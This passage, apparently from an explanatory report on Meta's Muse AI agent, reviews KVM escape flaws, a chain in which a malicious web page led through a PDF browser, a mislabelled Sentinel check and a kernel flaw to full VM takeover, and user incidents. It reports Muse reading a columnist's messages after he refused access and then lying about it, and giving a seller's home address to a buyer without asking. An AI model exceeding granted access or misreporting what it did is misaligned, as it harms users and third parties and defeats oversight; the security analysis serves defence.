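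The repair came out 54 days before Meta's push began, so it is a little puzzling that a related vulnerability was still a problem at the end of August. Some of Meta's servers may still have been running an old kernel, which would be a lapse in ordinary maintenance. Or someone may have found a similar mistake in nearby code, because a famous flaw often draws researchers to the code around it, where they find others that the original repair doesn't cover. The second explanation fits a sudden spike in reports better, but "related to" is too vague to show which is right.

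### More escapes to come

KVM had other escapes in 2026 besides Januscape. VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* describes a flaw in KVM on arm64, a different family of processors, that let a guest run commands with the privileges of the host's kernel. Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* covers another guest-to-host flaw in KVM.

Other companies that rent out machines have the same problem. On the day Koebler's article appeared, *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that the hosting company Vercel had confirmed a full escape from a virtual machine. A month earlier, Firecracker, a program that uses KVM to run small virtual machines, had withstood a similar test.

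According to MIT's course notes, researchers find a way out of a virtual machine less than once a year. That rate now looks too low, which changes how we should judge Meta's outer barrier. As an invented example, suppose researchers publish three usable KVM escapes a year and Meta takes two weeks to repair all its servers after each. For about six weeks a year, or 12% of the time, anyone who read the security news would know of a possible way out of a Muse machine. If Meta took two days instead, the figure would be under 2%. The example illustrates why we can learn more about Muse's safety from the speed of Meta's repairs than from its choice of KVM.

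Virtual machines are still a better choice than containers on shared machines, because with containers a single kernel flaw could have given access to other users.

### What Meta changed

The executives' post describes the repairs only in general terms. One was to "reduce the surface area accessible to Hatch agents". Engineers use "surface area" for all the code and services to which an attacker can send something. Every virtual device, internal service or optional feature that an agent can use is another place where a mistake might let it escape. Turning off nested virtualisation would be a typical way to reduce the surface area, though the post doesn't list the features Meta removed. Turning off a feature can also block flaws in its code that nobody has found yet.

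The other was to "constrain port/IP destinations Hatch and VMVM hosts can reach". VMVM seems to be an internal name for one of Meta's virtual machine systems. An IP address identifies a computer and a port number identifies a service on it, so Meta limited which computers and services these systems could contact.

Limits like these reduce what an attacker can do after an escape, but they don't prevent the escape itself. If a program gets out of its virtual machine and takes control of a server that can contact any database in the company, the attacker can try to get into all of them. If the network accepts only the few connections that Muse needs, the attacker is largely stuck on that server. Other equipment on the network has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who controls the server could remove any that the server itself enforced.

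The limits also do little to protect the other Muse users on that server, because an attacker doesn't need the network to reach virtual machines on the same server. Only repairing the flaws, or removing the features that contain them, protects those users.

### The claim about Meta's databases

Koebler reports that at least one vulnerability could have let a normal Muse user access data in sensitive internal Meta databases. This is the most alarming claim in the article, and Koebler attributes it to internal security documentation and posts that 404 Media saw, as well as to the anonymous source. The network limits are also consistent with the claim, because Meta would have had little reason to reduce the number of places these hosts could contact if none of those places were important.

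Still, the claim is about what an attacker could have done. Koebler doesn't identify the databases, so they might have held users' private messages or much less sensitive data. An attacker who reached a database might also have needed a password for it. The documents aren't public, and Koebler quotes the executives' post much more than the security documentation, so outsiders can't check how many steps an attacker would have needed to get from a Muse account to the data.

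Other outlets don't add to the evidence. For example, Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026) takes its information from Koebler. It attributes the claim about confidential services to the executives' post, but Koebler attributes it to the source and the internal documents.

### "Half-baked protections"

The anonymous source also felt that security teams had to push out fixes as quickly as possible without delaying the launch, and that this led to "half-baked protections being rushed out". Many senior engineers, the source told Koebler, thought Hatch would inevitably lead to "a massive data breach".

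Both charges rest on this one person's account. The source is credible on the general story, since the executives' post confirms the spike, the haste and the dates, but the post can't confirm that the protections were poor. A network rule that an engineer writes in an afternoon may work well, though a fix can also block one published attack without correcting the underlying mistake. Someone would need to examine Meta's fixes to tell which happened, and nobody outside the company has published such an examination.

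The charge about haste is more plausible than the charge about quality. Eleven days is very little time to change and test the network rules and server software behind a product for millions of people. If the work continued after the launch, as the post suggests, Meta began admitting the public before its engineers had finished everything they thought worth doing. That is relevant to whether Muse had met Shah's "minimum bar".

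A Meta spokesperson replied in general terms, telling Koebler that the company was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private". They pointed to built-in protections and, in the part of the statement that Europa Press carries in Spanish, to controls that let people decide how they use the agent. Meta said it had strengthened Muse through extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty programme, and that this work was continuing.

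The user controls don't protect against an escape from a neighbour's machine, because someone who refuses every approval request is just as exposed as someone who approves them all. Meta's testing is a much better answer to this risk. Testing is meant to find vulnerabilities before the public has access, and Meta's engineers did find these, after which executives put several teams on the problem. Koebler notes that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch. Meta did not dispute the spike, the database claim or the source's description of the fixes, but companies often avoid discussing particular flaws, so this is only weak evidence that the source was right.

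The prediction of a breach is harder to weigh because it is secondhand and has no date. We don't know how many engineers "many" means, or whether they expected an escape or some simpler failure. Engineers who spend their nights fixing escapes will naturally be pessimistic about further ones, but they also know the system better than anyone who has written about it publicly.

### Since the launch

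No public report up to early December 2026 describes anyone using a KVM escape against Muse. The security problems that have come to light since launch took other routes:

- In September, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into one user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story. An escape goes in the opposite direction, out of a machine and into the server.
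- In October, Meta suspended Muse's feature for sharing chats after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some with internal company documents in them. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, traces this to the sharing feature, so nobody needed to break out of anything.
- In November, researchers found a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a malicious web page, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reports.

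James did not demonstrate the escape that Muse claimed to have made, which would in any case have been only from the cell.

Meta has also had a data breach since the launch. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen credentials to get into Meta's repositories on GitHub, a service that stores software code. They took source code and personal information, mostly about employees in the United States. This was not the breach the source predicted. An attacker with stolen credentials can get in without exploiting Muse or KVM.

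Three quiet months are mildly reassuring about escapes, but they are weak evidence against the engineers' prediction. Suppose the chance of a massive breach through Muse in the first year were 90%, with the risk spread evenly over the year. The chance of no such breach in the 88 days from the launch to 5 December would still be about 57% (0.1^(88/365)). If the yearly chance were 20%, it would be about 95%. Someone who had thought the two yearly figures equally likely would now lower their probability that the 90% figure is right from 50% to about 38%.

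Even that assumes we would have heard about an escape. An attacker who escaped and quietly copied data would have good reason to keep the method secret so they could use it again. Only Meta can examine the servers for signs of this, so users would have to rely on Meta to notice the intrusion and tell them.

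## Can a malicious web page take over a user's Muse?

In the autumn of 2026, a malicious web page could take over a user's Muse. The security firm NebuSec took over a Muse machine in a laboratory test that began with the agent opening such a page, and published the results on 20 November. NebuSec said Muse's team had fixed all the flaws by then.

This was one of at least five findings that outside researchers made public in Muse's first 11 weeks. Meta rates incidents on a five-point SEV scale, where a lower number is more severe, but only one of the five findings has a publicly known rating.

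| Made public | Finder | What an attacker could reach | What the user had to do | Meta's rating | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher | The agent, through Muse's Mac app | Have malware already running on the Mac | "Local privilege escalation"; no known SEV level | Meta removed a hidden setting within a day |
| 22 September | Peter James, a Muse user | 6.8 GB of files, which James exported from his own account | Ask Muse for the files | Reportedly intended behaviour | None reported |
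| 25 September | An unnamed researcher | The user's virtual machine, including emails and files | Open a malicious link and click "Allow" | SEV-2, then SEV-3 | A clearer warning |
| By 20 October | Outside researchers | Links to more than 6,800 shared chats | Share a chat | None known | Meta suspended sharing |
| 20 November | NebuSec | Chats and memories, then the whole virtual machine | Give Muse a job that led it to a malicious page | None known | Meta fixed every flaw, according to NebuSec |

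### From a web page to the whole machine

NebuSec combined three flaws. The first was in Chromium, which Muse uses for side jobs such as turning a web page into a PDF (Cornelißen, *Meta Muse*, 2026). When Muse exported a malicious page, the page could run its own code inside the runtime cell, the container that confines the agent.

The next flaw was in Sentinel, the process that checks what leaves the machine. Sentinel put certain outgoing requests in the wrong category, so the attacker's code could send the user's conversations and the agent's stored memories to an outside server without an approval request. The last flaw was in the Linux kernel, which the cell shares with the rest of the virtual machine. It let NebuSec break out of the cell and take full control.

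That gave NebuSec access to the stored credentials, the user's files and Sentinel itself, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). The researchers did not break out to the physical server or reach any other user's machine.

The user didn't have to do anything careless. Someone might ask Muse to save a few articles about mortgages as PDFs, and one of them might be on a site the attacker controls. No approval prompt would appear, so even a user who reads every prompt closely could not have refused.

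Meta's efforts to make the model resist prompt injection wouldn't have helped much either, because NebuSec's page attacked the browser's code. An agent whose model ignored every injected instruction would still have been vulnerable if it opened the page in the same browser.

It is a little surprising that a browser was the way into the cell, because XenoSpectrum describes Muse's browser as running in a separate environment, away from the user's files. Both accounts could be right if Muse does its ordinary browsing there but uses another copy of Chromium in the cell to make PDFs. James found tools for building PDFs and scripts for capturing pages with a browser among the exported files, which fits this explanation. If so, Meta guarded against dangerous web pages in the main browser but left the smaller one exposed to them.

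NebuSec could also change the conversations and memories it reached, and those changes could do harm long after the theft. For example, an attacker could plant a false bank account number for the user's landlord and wait until the rent is due. The false number would remain even after the flaws were fixed.

A malicious web page also lets an attacker target many people with little effort, because the same page can attack every agent that opens it. Muse had 2.5 million users on 16 October. If the agents of one in 1,000 of them had opened such a page, the attacker could have taken over 2,500 machines without moving from one to another.

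There is no sign that anyone did this. But The Hacker News notes that NebuSec's account doesn't establish whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes, and Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research.

### A link and a click on "Allow"

An earlier flaw also gave access to a user's virtual machine, but exploiting it required more action from the user. An outside researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, and The Information described it on 25 September, based on an internal incident report. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story, Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest level, typically used for incidents with significant impact.

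Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3, probably because the attack worked only if the user opened a malicious link and then clicked "Allow". Many people who opened the link would not click "Allow".

Still, a click on "Allow" is weaker protection in Muse than in most software, because Muse asks for permission as part of its normal work and users get used to granting it. Suppose an attacker sent the link to a million users, 1% opened it and 30% of those clicked "Allow". At these made-up rates, the attacker would get 3,000 people's emails and files. SEV-3 seems reasonable for the danger to a typical user but rather low for the harm a large campaign could do.

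The fix Reuters reported was a clearer safety warning in Muse. This makes sense if the "Allow" button worked as Meta intended and people didn't understand what they were allowing, but a warning is a poor fix for a mistake in the code. Meta had also written in 2025 that users might confirm warnings without reading them. Meta may have changed the code as well, but Reuters' account covers only the warning.

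The Muse Secure VM was already in place, and its isolation would not have stopped an attacker from using this flaw to get in. Sheasha described the VM by name on 8 September, along with Sentinel and the runtime cell, so at least one secondary report was wrong to present it as Meta's response to the flaw.

### The flaw in the Mac app

Wardle, a former employee of NASA and the National Security Agency, found a way to take over the agent from the user's own computer. On 17 September, Meta released a Mac version of Muse that could, with permission, access local files, messages, notes and calendars. Four days later, Wardle disclosed that malware on the Mac could use a hidden setting in the app to capture the token used to control the agent. The malware needed no special macOS permissions, according to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). In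 a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan from it.

Meta fixed the flaw within a day of its disclosure by removing the setting from the public version of the app, and Wardle confirmed on 22 September that the fix worked. That same day, however, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Meta had yet to comment or issue a patch.

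According to Columbus, Meta's David Singleton described the flaw as a local privilege escalation, not a remotely exploitable one. This means the attacker must already be running a program on the victim's Mac and uses the flaw to gain more privileges. That description is accurate, and it makes the flaw much less serious than one that works from a web page, since malware on a Mac can do a lot of damage without Muse.

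A Mac normally prompts the user for permission before a program can read messages or calendars, and new malware would have to get past those prompts. Gonzales (2026), in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*, explains that malware could instead abuse the permissions the user had already given Muse. A web page could start the attack indirectly because, as Wardle pointed out, an attacker might trick someone into running a harmful command on their own Mac.

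Columbus is strictly correct that this flaw didn't defeat the cloud protections, since Wardle didn't break into the credential store or get past Sentinel. However, Sentinel is meant to protect the user from the agent, and a stolen token lets an attacker give the agent orders as if they were the user. If the token also let the attacker answer approval requests, they could have approved actions that Sentinel was supposed to check with the user. Neither Columbus nor Gonzales reports whether this was possible.

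### The exported files and the shared chats

When James reported the export of his files to Meta, the company reportedly responded that Muse was working as intended.

That answer is fair on the main point, since Meta presents the machine as the user's own computer, and people can usually copy the files on their own computers. Much of what James learned was more embarrassing for Meta than dangerous to users. For instance, configuration files listed connectors for services such as Slack and Dropbox that Meta had apparently not released yet.

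James found system files from Ubuntu, while Sheasha wrote that the cell contains Debian, the version of Linux on which Ubuntu is based. The archive also contained the scripts that build and launch the cell, which would normally run outside it. These details might mean that some of the files came from the protected side of the machine, as Muse's claim of an escape would suggest. More likely, Meta had changed the cell's version of Linux and left copies of the scripts inside. A copy of the protected side should have included the credential store, but the only sensitive keys James reports are SSH keys, which he did not test.

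*One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that researchers made the October finding by locating the links in passive DNS records, which required no break-in. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and several companies keep searchable records of the names that computers have looked up. A private link protects a chat only while strangers can't find it, so these records exposed chats whose owners had probably meant to share them with one or two people.

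Cornelißen adds that the names alone revealed some of what the chats were about. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) stresses that anyone could do this without hacking skills. This is the only one of the five findings in which outsiders are known to have found strangers' private material. It did not involve the virtual machine or Sentinel, and neither could protect the copy of a chat that became available on the web once a user shared it.

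### Are any of these the same flaw?

Several of these reports came out within a week of one another, but the Mac flaw and the bug bounty flaw are separate problems. Wardle's finding about the Mac flaw was already public when The Information described the bug bounty flaw as previously undisclosed. The Mac flaw also required malware on the user's Mac, whereas the bug bounty flaw required the user to click a link.

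James's export is probably separate from the bug bounty flaw too. He used the same programme and also obtained files from a virtual machine, but he published his account three days before The Information's story, needed no malicious link, and got a very different response from Meta.

The bug bounty flaw and NebuSec's chain are harder to tell apart, since both could start with a link and end with access to a user's virtual machine. The Hacker News distinguishes NebuSec's work from the Mac flaw but doesn't compare it with the bug bounty flaw. The best evidence that they are separate is that the bug bounty flaw involved a click on "Allow", while NebuSec's attack produced no prompt. They might still share an underlying mistake. A reasonable count is four security flaws or groups of flaws, plus an export that showed how much data Muse would provide on request.

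### What Meta pays for

Meta's awards for Muse flaws give some idea of how it ranks the risks. The overall maximum of $300,000 and the limit of $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user match what Meta has offered for flaws in its other products:

| Flaw in Meta's other products | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code on a phone through one of Meta's apps | $300,000 |
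| Taking over someone's account | $130,000 |
| Bypassing two-factor authentication | $20,000 |
| Revealing who administers a page | $5,000 |

Meta treats tricking one person's Muse about as seriously as stealing one person's Facebook or Instagram account. The comparison makes sense because both let an attacker act as the victim. A hijacked Muse could be worse, since it may have access to the victim's email and bank card as well. But prompt injection is probably easier than stealing a well-protected account, and a company can't offer very large rewards for an attack that researchers may manage every week.

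The top award is only 2.3 times as large as the award for one hijacked user. That top award, $300,000, is presumably for attacks that reach Meta's own systems and other users, which Meta puts in its highest class of risk for Muse. If awards rose in proportion to the number of victims, the gap would be much larger, because a single server could hold hundreds of Muse machines. Meta seems to have fitted Muse into its existing scale of awards, which has the same maximum. The amounts therefore show how Meta ranks these risks much better than they show how far apart it thinks they are.

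These are maximums, and researchers often get less. Under its *Payout guidelines*, Meta starts from the highest award in a category and deducts for anything that makes an attack less dangerous. For some flaws in its phone apps, the award depends on how many actions the victim must take, according to Meta's *Mobile remote code execution*. An attack that needs none is "0-click", while one that requires the victim to answer a call is "1-click".

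Bounty awards and SEV levels are separate systems, but the same reasoning would explain why Meta lowered its rating of the flaw that needed a click on "Allow". By that standard, NebuSec's attack was more serious, because although the victim had to have asked Muse for something, they didn't have to approve anything or even see the malicious page.

### Did the containment work?

Meta has a good case that its outer barrier worked. None of these researchers got from one Muse virtual machine into another or onto the server underneath, even when NebuSec took full control of one.

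The bounty programme also did some of what Meta wanted. It received a report of the flaw that The Information described, and NebuSec reported its findings to Muse's team and waited for the fixes before publishing. Meta also fixed the Mac app quickly, but after Wardle had made the flaw public. Large awards for finding flaws in a new product attract many skilled people, so a handful of findings in 11 weeks doesn't show that Meta built Muse badly.

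The inner barrier did much worse. Sheasha wrote that the agent doesn't see real credentials and can't override Sentinel. But until Meta fixed the flaws, an attacker using NebuSec's methods could get the credentials and send data without going through Sentinel, which left the machine's user with very little protection.

NebuSec was less critical, saying that each control had worked as designed. That is hard to accept for Sentinel, which let private chats through because it misjudged the requests carrying them. The remark makes more sense as praise for the overall design, because Meta had built the separate cell, the credential store and the checkpoint it described. An attacker still needed to find only one flaw at each step, and Cornelißen points out that no layer made up for the failure of the one before it.

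The kernel flaw was the most damaging because the cell, the credential store and Sentinel all run on the same virtual machine. Once NebuSec controlled that machine's kernel, all three protections failed. Cornelißen recommends checking outgoing traffic from outside the machine. He also advises anyone who keeps credentials on the same machine to use ones that expire soon and give access to as little as possible.

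Fixing Muse wouldn't cancel any credentials that an attacker had already copied, either. People would have to change their passwords and disconnect accounts, and some might not know which ones to start with. This is a particular problem for employers, because employees can connect work accounts to Muse and Columbus found no central view that would let a company's security team see what the agent can access. Some tools track only connections made through OAuth, the usual way to link accounts without sharing a password, so they would miss an API key, a kind of password for programs, that an employee had given to Muse.

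On this evidence, Meta's design protected other users but did not reliably protect the user whose agent opened a malicious page. The flaws NebuSec used may have been fixed, but researchers regularly find new ones in browsers and the Linux kernel, so someone could build a similar chain of exploits. Meta could make that much harder by generating PDFs in a browser outside the cell and moving Sentinel off the user's virtual machine, but it has not announced either change.

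## Do permissions and approvals keep Muse to what users want?

Permissions and approvals don't reliably keep Muse to what users want. In several cases with no attacker, Muse used access its users had probably given it, but in ways they didn't expect or want. Sentinel can't prevent much of this, because it asks for approval only when no existing permission covers an action. So someone who grants a broader permission than they realise won't see the approval request that might have warned them. The launch-week report about private iCloud photos may be an example, but two later cases, both involving named members of the public, are more detailed.

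### The columnist's messages

Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his co-host on a technology podcast. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering "explicitly choosing not to let it have access".

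Muse probably found the messages on Aten's computer. Paul writes that Aten accused Muse of reading chats in the Messages app on his Mac. Only days earlier, Meta had released its Mac app, which could read messages with permission.

Aten may have refused one permission and granted another that covered the same data. For example, a Mac user can give a program full disk access, which lets it open the file where Messages stores conversations. If Aten declined to share his messages but granted full disk access through a general request to let Muse work on his Mac, he would be right that he had refused, but Muse could still have read them.

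AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleges that Muse uploaded old messages as well as current ones to Meta's cloud, even when users had told it not to. If so, Muse was probably reading the stored file, since old conversations are rarely on the screen. But Muse may instead have ignored Aten's refusal because of a fault in its own permission checks, which would be much worse for Meta.

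According to TechRadar, Muse then lied about what it had done when Aten questioned it. The false answer may not have been deliberate, because language models often can't identify the source of their information and generate a plausible explanation anyway. Either way, users can't rely on Muse's answers to find out what it has read. The activity log should be more dependable, provided it records what Muse reads as well as what it does.

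### The keyboard sale

YouTuber Matt Robb let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* reports that Muse accepted a low offer, gave out Robb's home address and told a buyer to come when Robb was away. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* reports that the buyer drove half an hour to collect a keyboard and left angry without it.

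Robb learned about the visit only afterwards, when Muse told him. He then instructed Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him first (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*).

Robb had clearly allowed Muse to deal with buyers. Selling something in person involves agreeing on a price, a place and a time, so a broad permission to manage the listings could have covered everything Muse did. But Robb doesn't seem to have understood the permission that way. A human assistant would probably have asked for the lowest acceptable price and the hours when Robb would be home.

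A permission system can't easily catch this kind of mistake, because Muse caused all the harm by sending messages. "Yes, it's still available" and "come to this address at six" are both replies to a buyer. If a user has allowed such replies, Sentinel would have to check the content of each one to detect that the second needs a person's approval. Robb's new instruction may help, but only if the model remembers and follows it. A Sentinel rule that held back any message containing the address would be safer.

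David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He said Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. As Sood points out, those earlier findings don't establish what happened in Robb's case. Robb's screenshots don't prove that Muse exceeded its permissions either.

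Even if Singleton is right about every earlier report, Meta may still have a problem, because its records of users tapping "approve" can't show what those users thought they were approving.

### How Muse can read Signal messages

In the third case, a Meta employee using Muse on her personal phone got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Paul reports that the employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and didn't recall anyone asking her to.

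Signal uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so Signal itself can't read it on the way. To show the message to the recipient, the device has to turn it back into ordinary text. Antipov (2026), in *Самый защищённый мессенджер не спас от ИИ*, explains that Muse got the messages after the device had decrypted them and did not break Signal's encryption.

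To find out how, Paul got help from people at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's social effects. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, and used permissions it had received during setup.

**On Android, Muse read the notifications.** When a Signal message arrives, the phone can show the sender's name and the text in a notification. Android lets users give an app access to all notifications, for example to show them on a smartwatch. An app with this access can read the displayed text without opening Signal or connecting to it.

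An unrelated criminal case shows how much notifications can reveal. TechRadar's *iPhone owners urged to change this key privacy setting* reports that the FBI recovered Signal messages from an iPhone's notification database after the owner had deleted the app. The FBI recovered only incoming messages, because a phone doesn't notify its owner about messages they send. Muse would miss sent messages on Android for the same reason, so it might remind people to answer messages they have already answered.

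**On the Mac, Muse used accessibility tools and screenshots.** Apple built the accessibility tools for people with disabilities. They let a program read the text and buttons in other programs' windows and press those buttons. A screenshot shows the agent whatever is visible, including an open Signal chat. An agent that operates a Mac needs something like these permissions, but they aren't limited to the apps its user had in mind.

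The same requests failed on an iPhone. Apple sandboxes apps on iPhones and iPads, confining each app to its own data, but Mac users can let a program read the whole disk, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026).

Meta's virtual machine can't prevent any of this, however well isolated it is, because the Muse app on a phone or Mac is meant to send data to it. Muse's model runs in the cloud, so the text of a Signal message has to leave the user's device before the model can write a reminder about it.

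Sentinel doesn't help much either, because it checks what leaves the virtual machine, and a reminder to the user discloses nothing to a stranger. The privacy loss has already happened by then, because text that was supposed to stay on the two sisters' devices is now also in Meta's cloud.

### Was notification access on by default?

A colleague replied to the employee that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. He said he discovered this after getting unsolicited chats about apps he hadn't connected.

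Meta disputes this. A spokesperson said that Android users must opt in to notification access and that the option is not specific to Muse, Ma reports. The spokesperson also said that Mac users must click "allow" for accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

Paul's tests don't settle the dispute. They confirm how Muse could get to the messages with permissions from its initial setup, but Paul doesn't describe testing whether notification access was already on before the user chose anything. The testers also asked Muse to read Signal, so they didn't reproduce the employee's case, in which Muse brought up a message in a reminder she hadn't asked for.

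Meta is probably right about Android itself. An ordinary app can't give itself access to other apps' notifications, and the user normally has to turn this on in the phone's settings. But the colleague may have been describing something slightly different:

- Muse may have its own notification setting, which is on by default once the user has given the app access in Android.
- People may confuse letting Muse send them notifications, which nearly every app asks for, with letting it read those from other apps.
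- The employees may have had a version of Muse with different defaults from the public one.

Anyone could test this by installing the public app on a new Android phone and recording every request and setting before granting anything.

How Muse got the Signal access affects how much blame Meta deserves, but not how that access works. Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples in Paul's article "isolated incidents". That may be a fair description of Robb's sale, which depended on a particular conversation with a buyer, but it doesn't fit the Signal access well, because the testers reproduced it on two different systems and Paul concluded that the problem was continuing and could affect other people.

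### Approving without reading

Meta could try to prevent such surprises by having Muse ask users for approval more often, but Meta executives told Axios at launch that users might start approving requests reflexively if Muse asked about every small action. They designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that users had already authorised.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose, with invented figures, that Muse asks for approval 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and that 10 of those requests are for things the user doesn't want. Suppose also that a user who reads one of those 10 requests refuses it 95% of the time.

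Someone who reads every request would approve an average of 0.5 unwanted actions a year (10 × 0.05). If they got used to tapping "approve" and read only one request in five, they would approve an average of 8.1 (10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.95)), about 16 times as many, even though Sentinel works the same way in both cases.

Now suppose Muse asks only twice a day, about the actions most likely to matter. These include 8 of the 10 unwanted ones, and the user now reads four requests in five. The user would stop about 6.1 unwanted actions (8 × 0.8 × 0.95), leaving 3.9, including the two that Muse never asked about. Under these assumptions, cutting the number of requests by 90% also halves the number of unwanted actions that go through.

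Meta's approach therefore makes sense, provided Meta chooses the right actions for Muse to ask about. If Muse had asked Robb about only one thing that day, it should have been the message with his home address. Meta's published examples of sensitive actions are emails and purchases, which don't cover that message.

Habitual approval helps attackers too, as with the September flaw that required a click on "Allow".

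### Did users agree to this?

Meta argues that these users chose to install an agent and chose what it could access. Roberts told Paul that Muse must see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can access other apps only with their explicit permission. On the Mac, it is hard to grant accessibility and screen recording permissions by accident. Users have to confirm twice that a program may record the screen, so they have some reason to expect that it will see what is there.

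The unwanted suggestions were also close to what Meta advertises. Many people would like an assistant to notice that they hadn't answered their sister, or that a chat with a colleague contained a good idea for work. Muse can't do this without reading messages. If it asked before reading each one, people could read the messages faster themselves.

The counterargument is that people can't meaningfully consent to something they don't understand. The Mac permissions describe technical functions, such as accessibility, so users have to work out for themselves that these include access to private conversations in Signal. Even someone who understands each permission may not foresee what Muse can do by combining two of them. And since Muse can act at any time, the user may have forgotten the setup screen by the time Muse uses the access granted there.

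Meta's description of the controls makes this misunderstanding more likely. In his launch message, Zuckerberg told people, "You choose which apps and services Muse has access to" (The National, 2026). A user who believed that and didn't see Signal in the list of connected apps would conclude that Muse couldn't read their Signal messages. Paul's tests showed that this conclusion could be wrong.

A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people in a conversation. The employee's sister presumably didn't know that her message might reach an AI agent, and neither Robles nor Aten's editor had set up Aten's copy of Muse. People have always been able to show a friend's message to someone else, but they usually know when they do it.

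Journalists have particular reason to worry about this, because a reporter who uses Signal to protect a source could expose the source's words through a notification setting. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, whose newsletter advises reporters on digital security, cited the Aten and Robb cases in warning that an agent like Muse, with wide access to someone's data, will not necessarily do exactly what that person wants.

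Meta seems right that users granted some permission, at least on the Mac, but those users probably didn't know what they were granting, as its critics argue. This matters because Muse's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for an action they couldn't reasonably have predicted from the permission they gave.

Meta could narrow the gap without having Muse ask about every message. Before Muse first reads notifications from a messaging app, it could name the app and ask whether to include it. Someone with five messaging apps would see five extra requests in total, too few to form a habit of ignoring them.

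### What Apple and Signal changed

Apple had begun to respond before Paul's November article. In early October, after complaints about Muse, it said it would flag AI agents' requests for data on Macs. In the week of 18 November, it changed macOS to give people more control over what agents can use. Antipov reports that Apple restricted the use of accessibility tools and added permissions specifically for AI agents.

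The Mac test therefore shows what Muse could do before the change, not necessarily what it can do on an updated computer. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) makes this point and adds that the update doesn't affect Android notifications. The site also reports that while Apple was testing more specific permissions, it didn't revoke access users had already approved. If that remained true in the final version, people who set up Muse in September would have to review their old choices themselves.

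Signal announced on 20 November that its app now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27, the current iPhone system, and blocks AI assistants from capturing the screen on Android. 송 (2026) reports in *시그널, 시리·제미나이의 화면 읽기 차단…iOS 27 앱서 스크린샷 기본 막는다* that these protections are mainly a response to assistants built into phones, such as Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini, and that Signal can't stop an assistant from accessing a device's files.

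These blocks don't prevent the kind of access revealed by the Meta employee's case. On Android, Muse could read the notification without taking a screenshot, and the iPhone had already denied its requests. Signal users can protect themselves by choosing "No Name or Content" in the app's notification settings, which leaves nothing useful in the preview for Muse to read, but they then have to open the app to see who has written. Alternatively, they can keep the previews and turn off Muse's notification access in Android.

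Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, proposed a more general solution, which is to give apps a technical way to refuse access to AI agents, according to Antipov. This would have protected the employee's messages even if she had misunderstood all her phone's settings. It would also let an app's maker overrule a user who understood the risk and wanted the agent's help, including someone who relies on an assistant because of a disability.

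### The companies that refuse agents

Amazon and JPMorgan Chase have already decided to turn away agents like Muse, even when a customer trusts Muse completely and gives it every permission it requests. Amazon is also fighting to keep out agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, Ma reports.

JPMorgan has good reason to be cautious. Hatch misdirected one tester's Chase Travel points before the launch, and mistakes with money can be just as hard to reverse. When a login and a payment both look legitimate, the bank can't easily tell whether its customer wanted the transaction or the agent misunderstood an instruction. A refusal avoids that problem without relying on Sentinel or on the customer's attention to prompts.

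Amazon's refusal is weaker evidence that Muse is unsafe. Amazon earns money from advertisements that shoppers see while they browse, and these have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. Both companies might also prefer customers to use services they control. Ma's account doesn't separate these motives from concern about safety, and the companies could easily have both.

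Refusing agents also has downsides for customers. Someone who struggles to use a bank's website may benefit more than most from an agent that can pay a bill. Ma also suggests that the network upgrades companies need to keep agents out may have contributed to a surge of outages in November.

A company also cannot fully enforce its refusal from its own servers. It can try to recognise and block Muse's cloud browser, but an agent operating the customer's own Mac is much harder to detect because it uses the customer's usual browser and internet connection. A bank may block Muse from its website but still send customers alerts about their balances and payments. Muse can read those alerts without contacting the bank if the customer has let it read notifications on an Android phone.

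## Did Muse mix up users' accounts or invent the messages?

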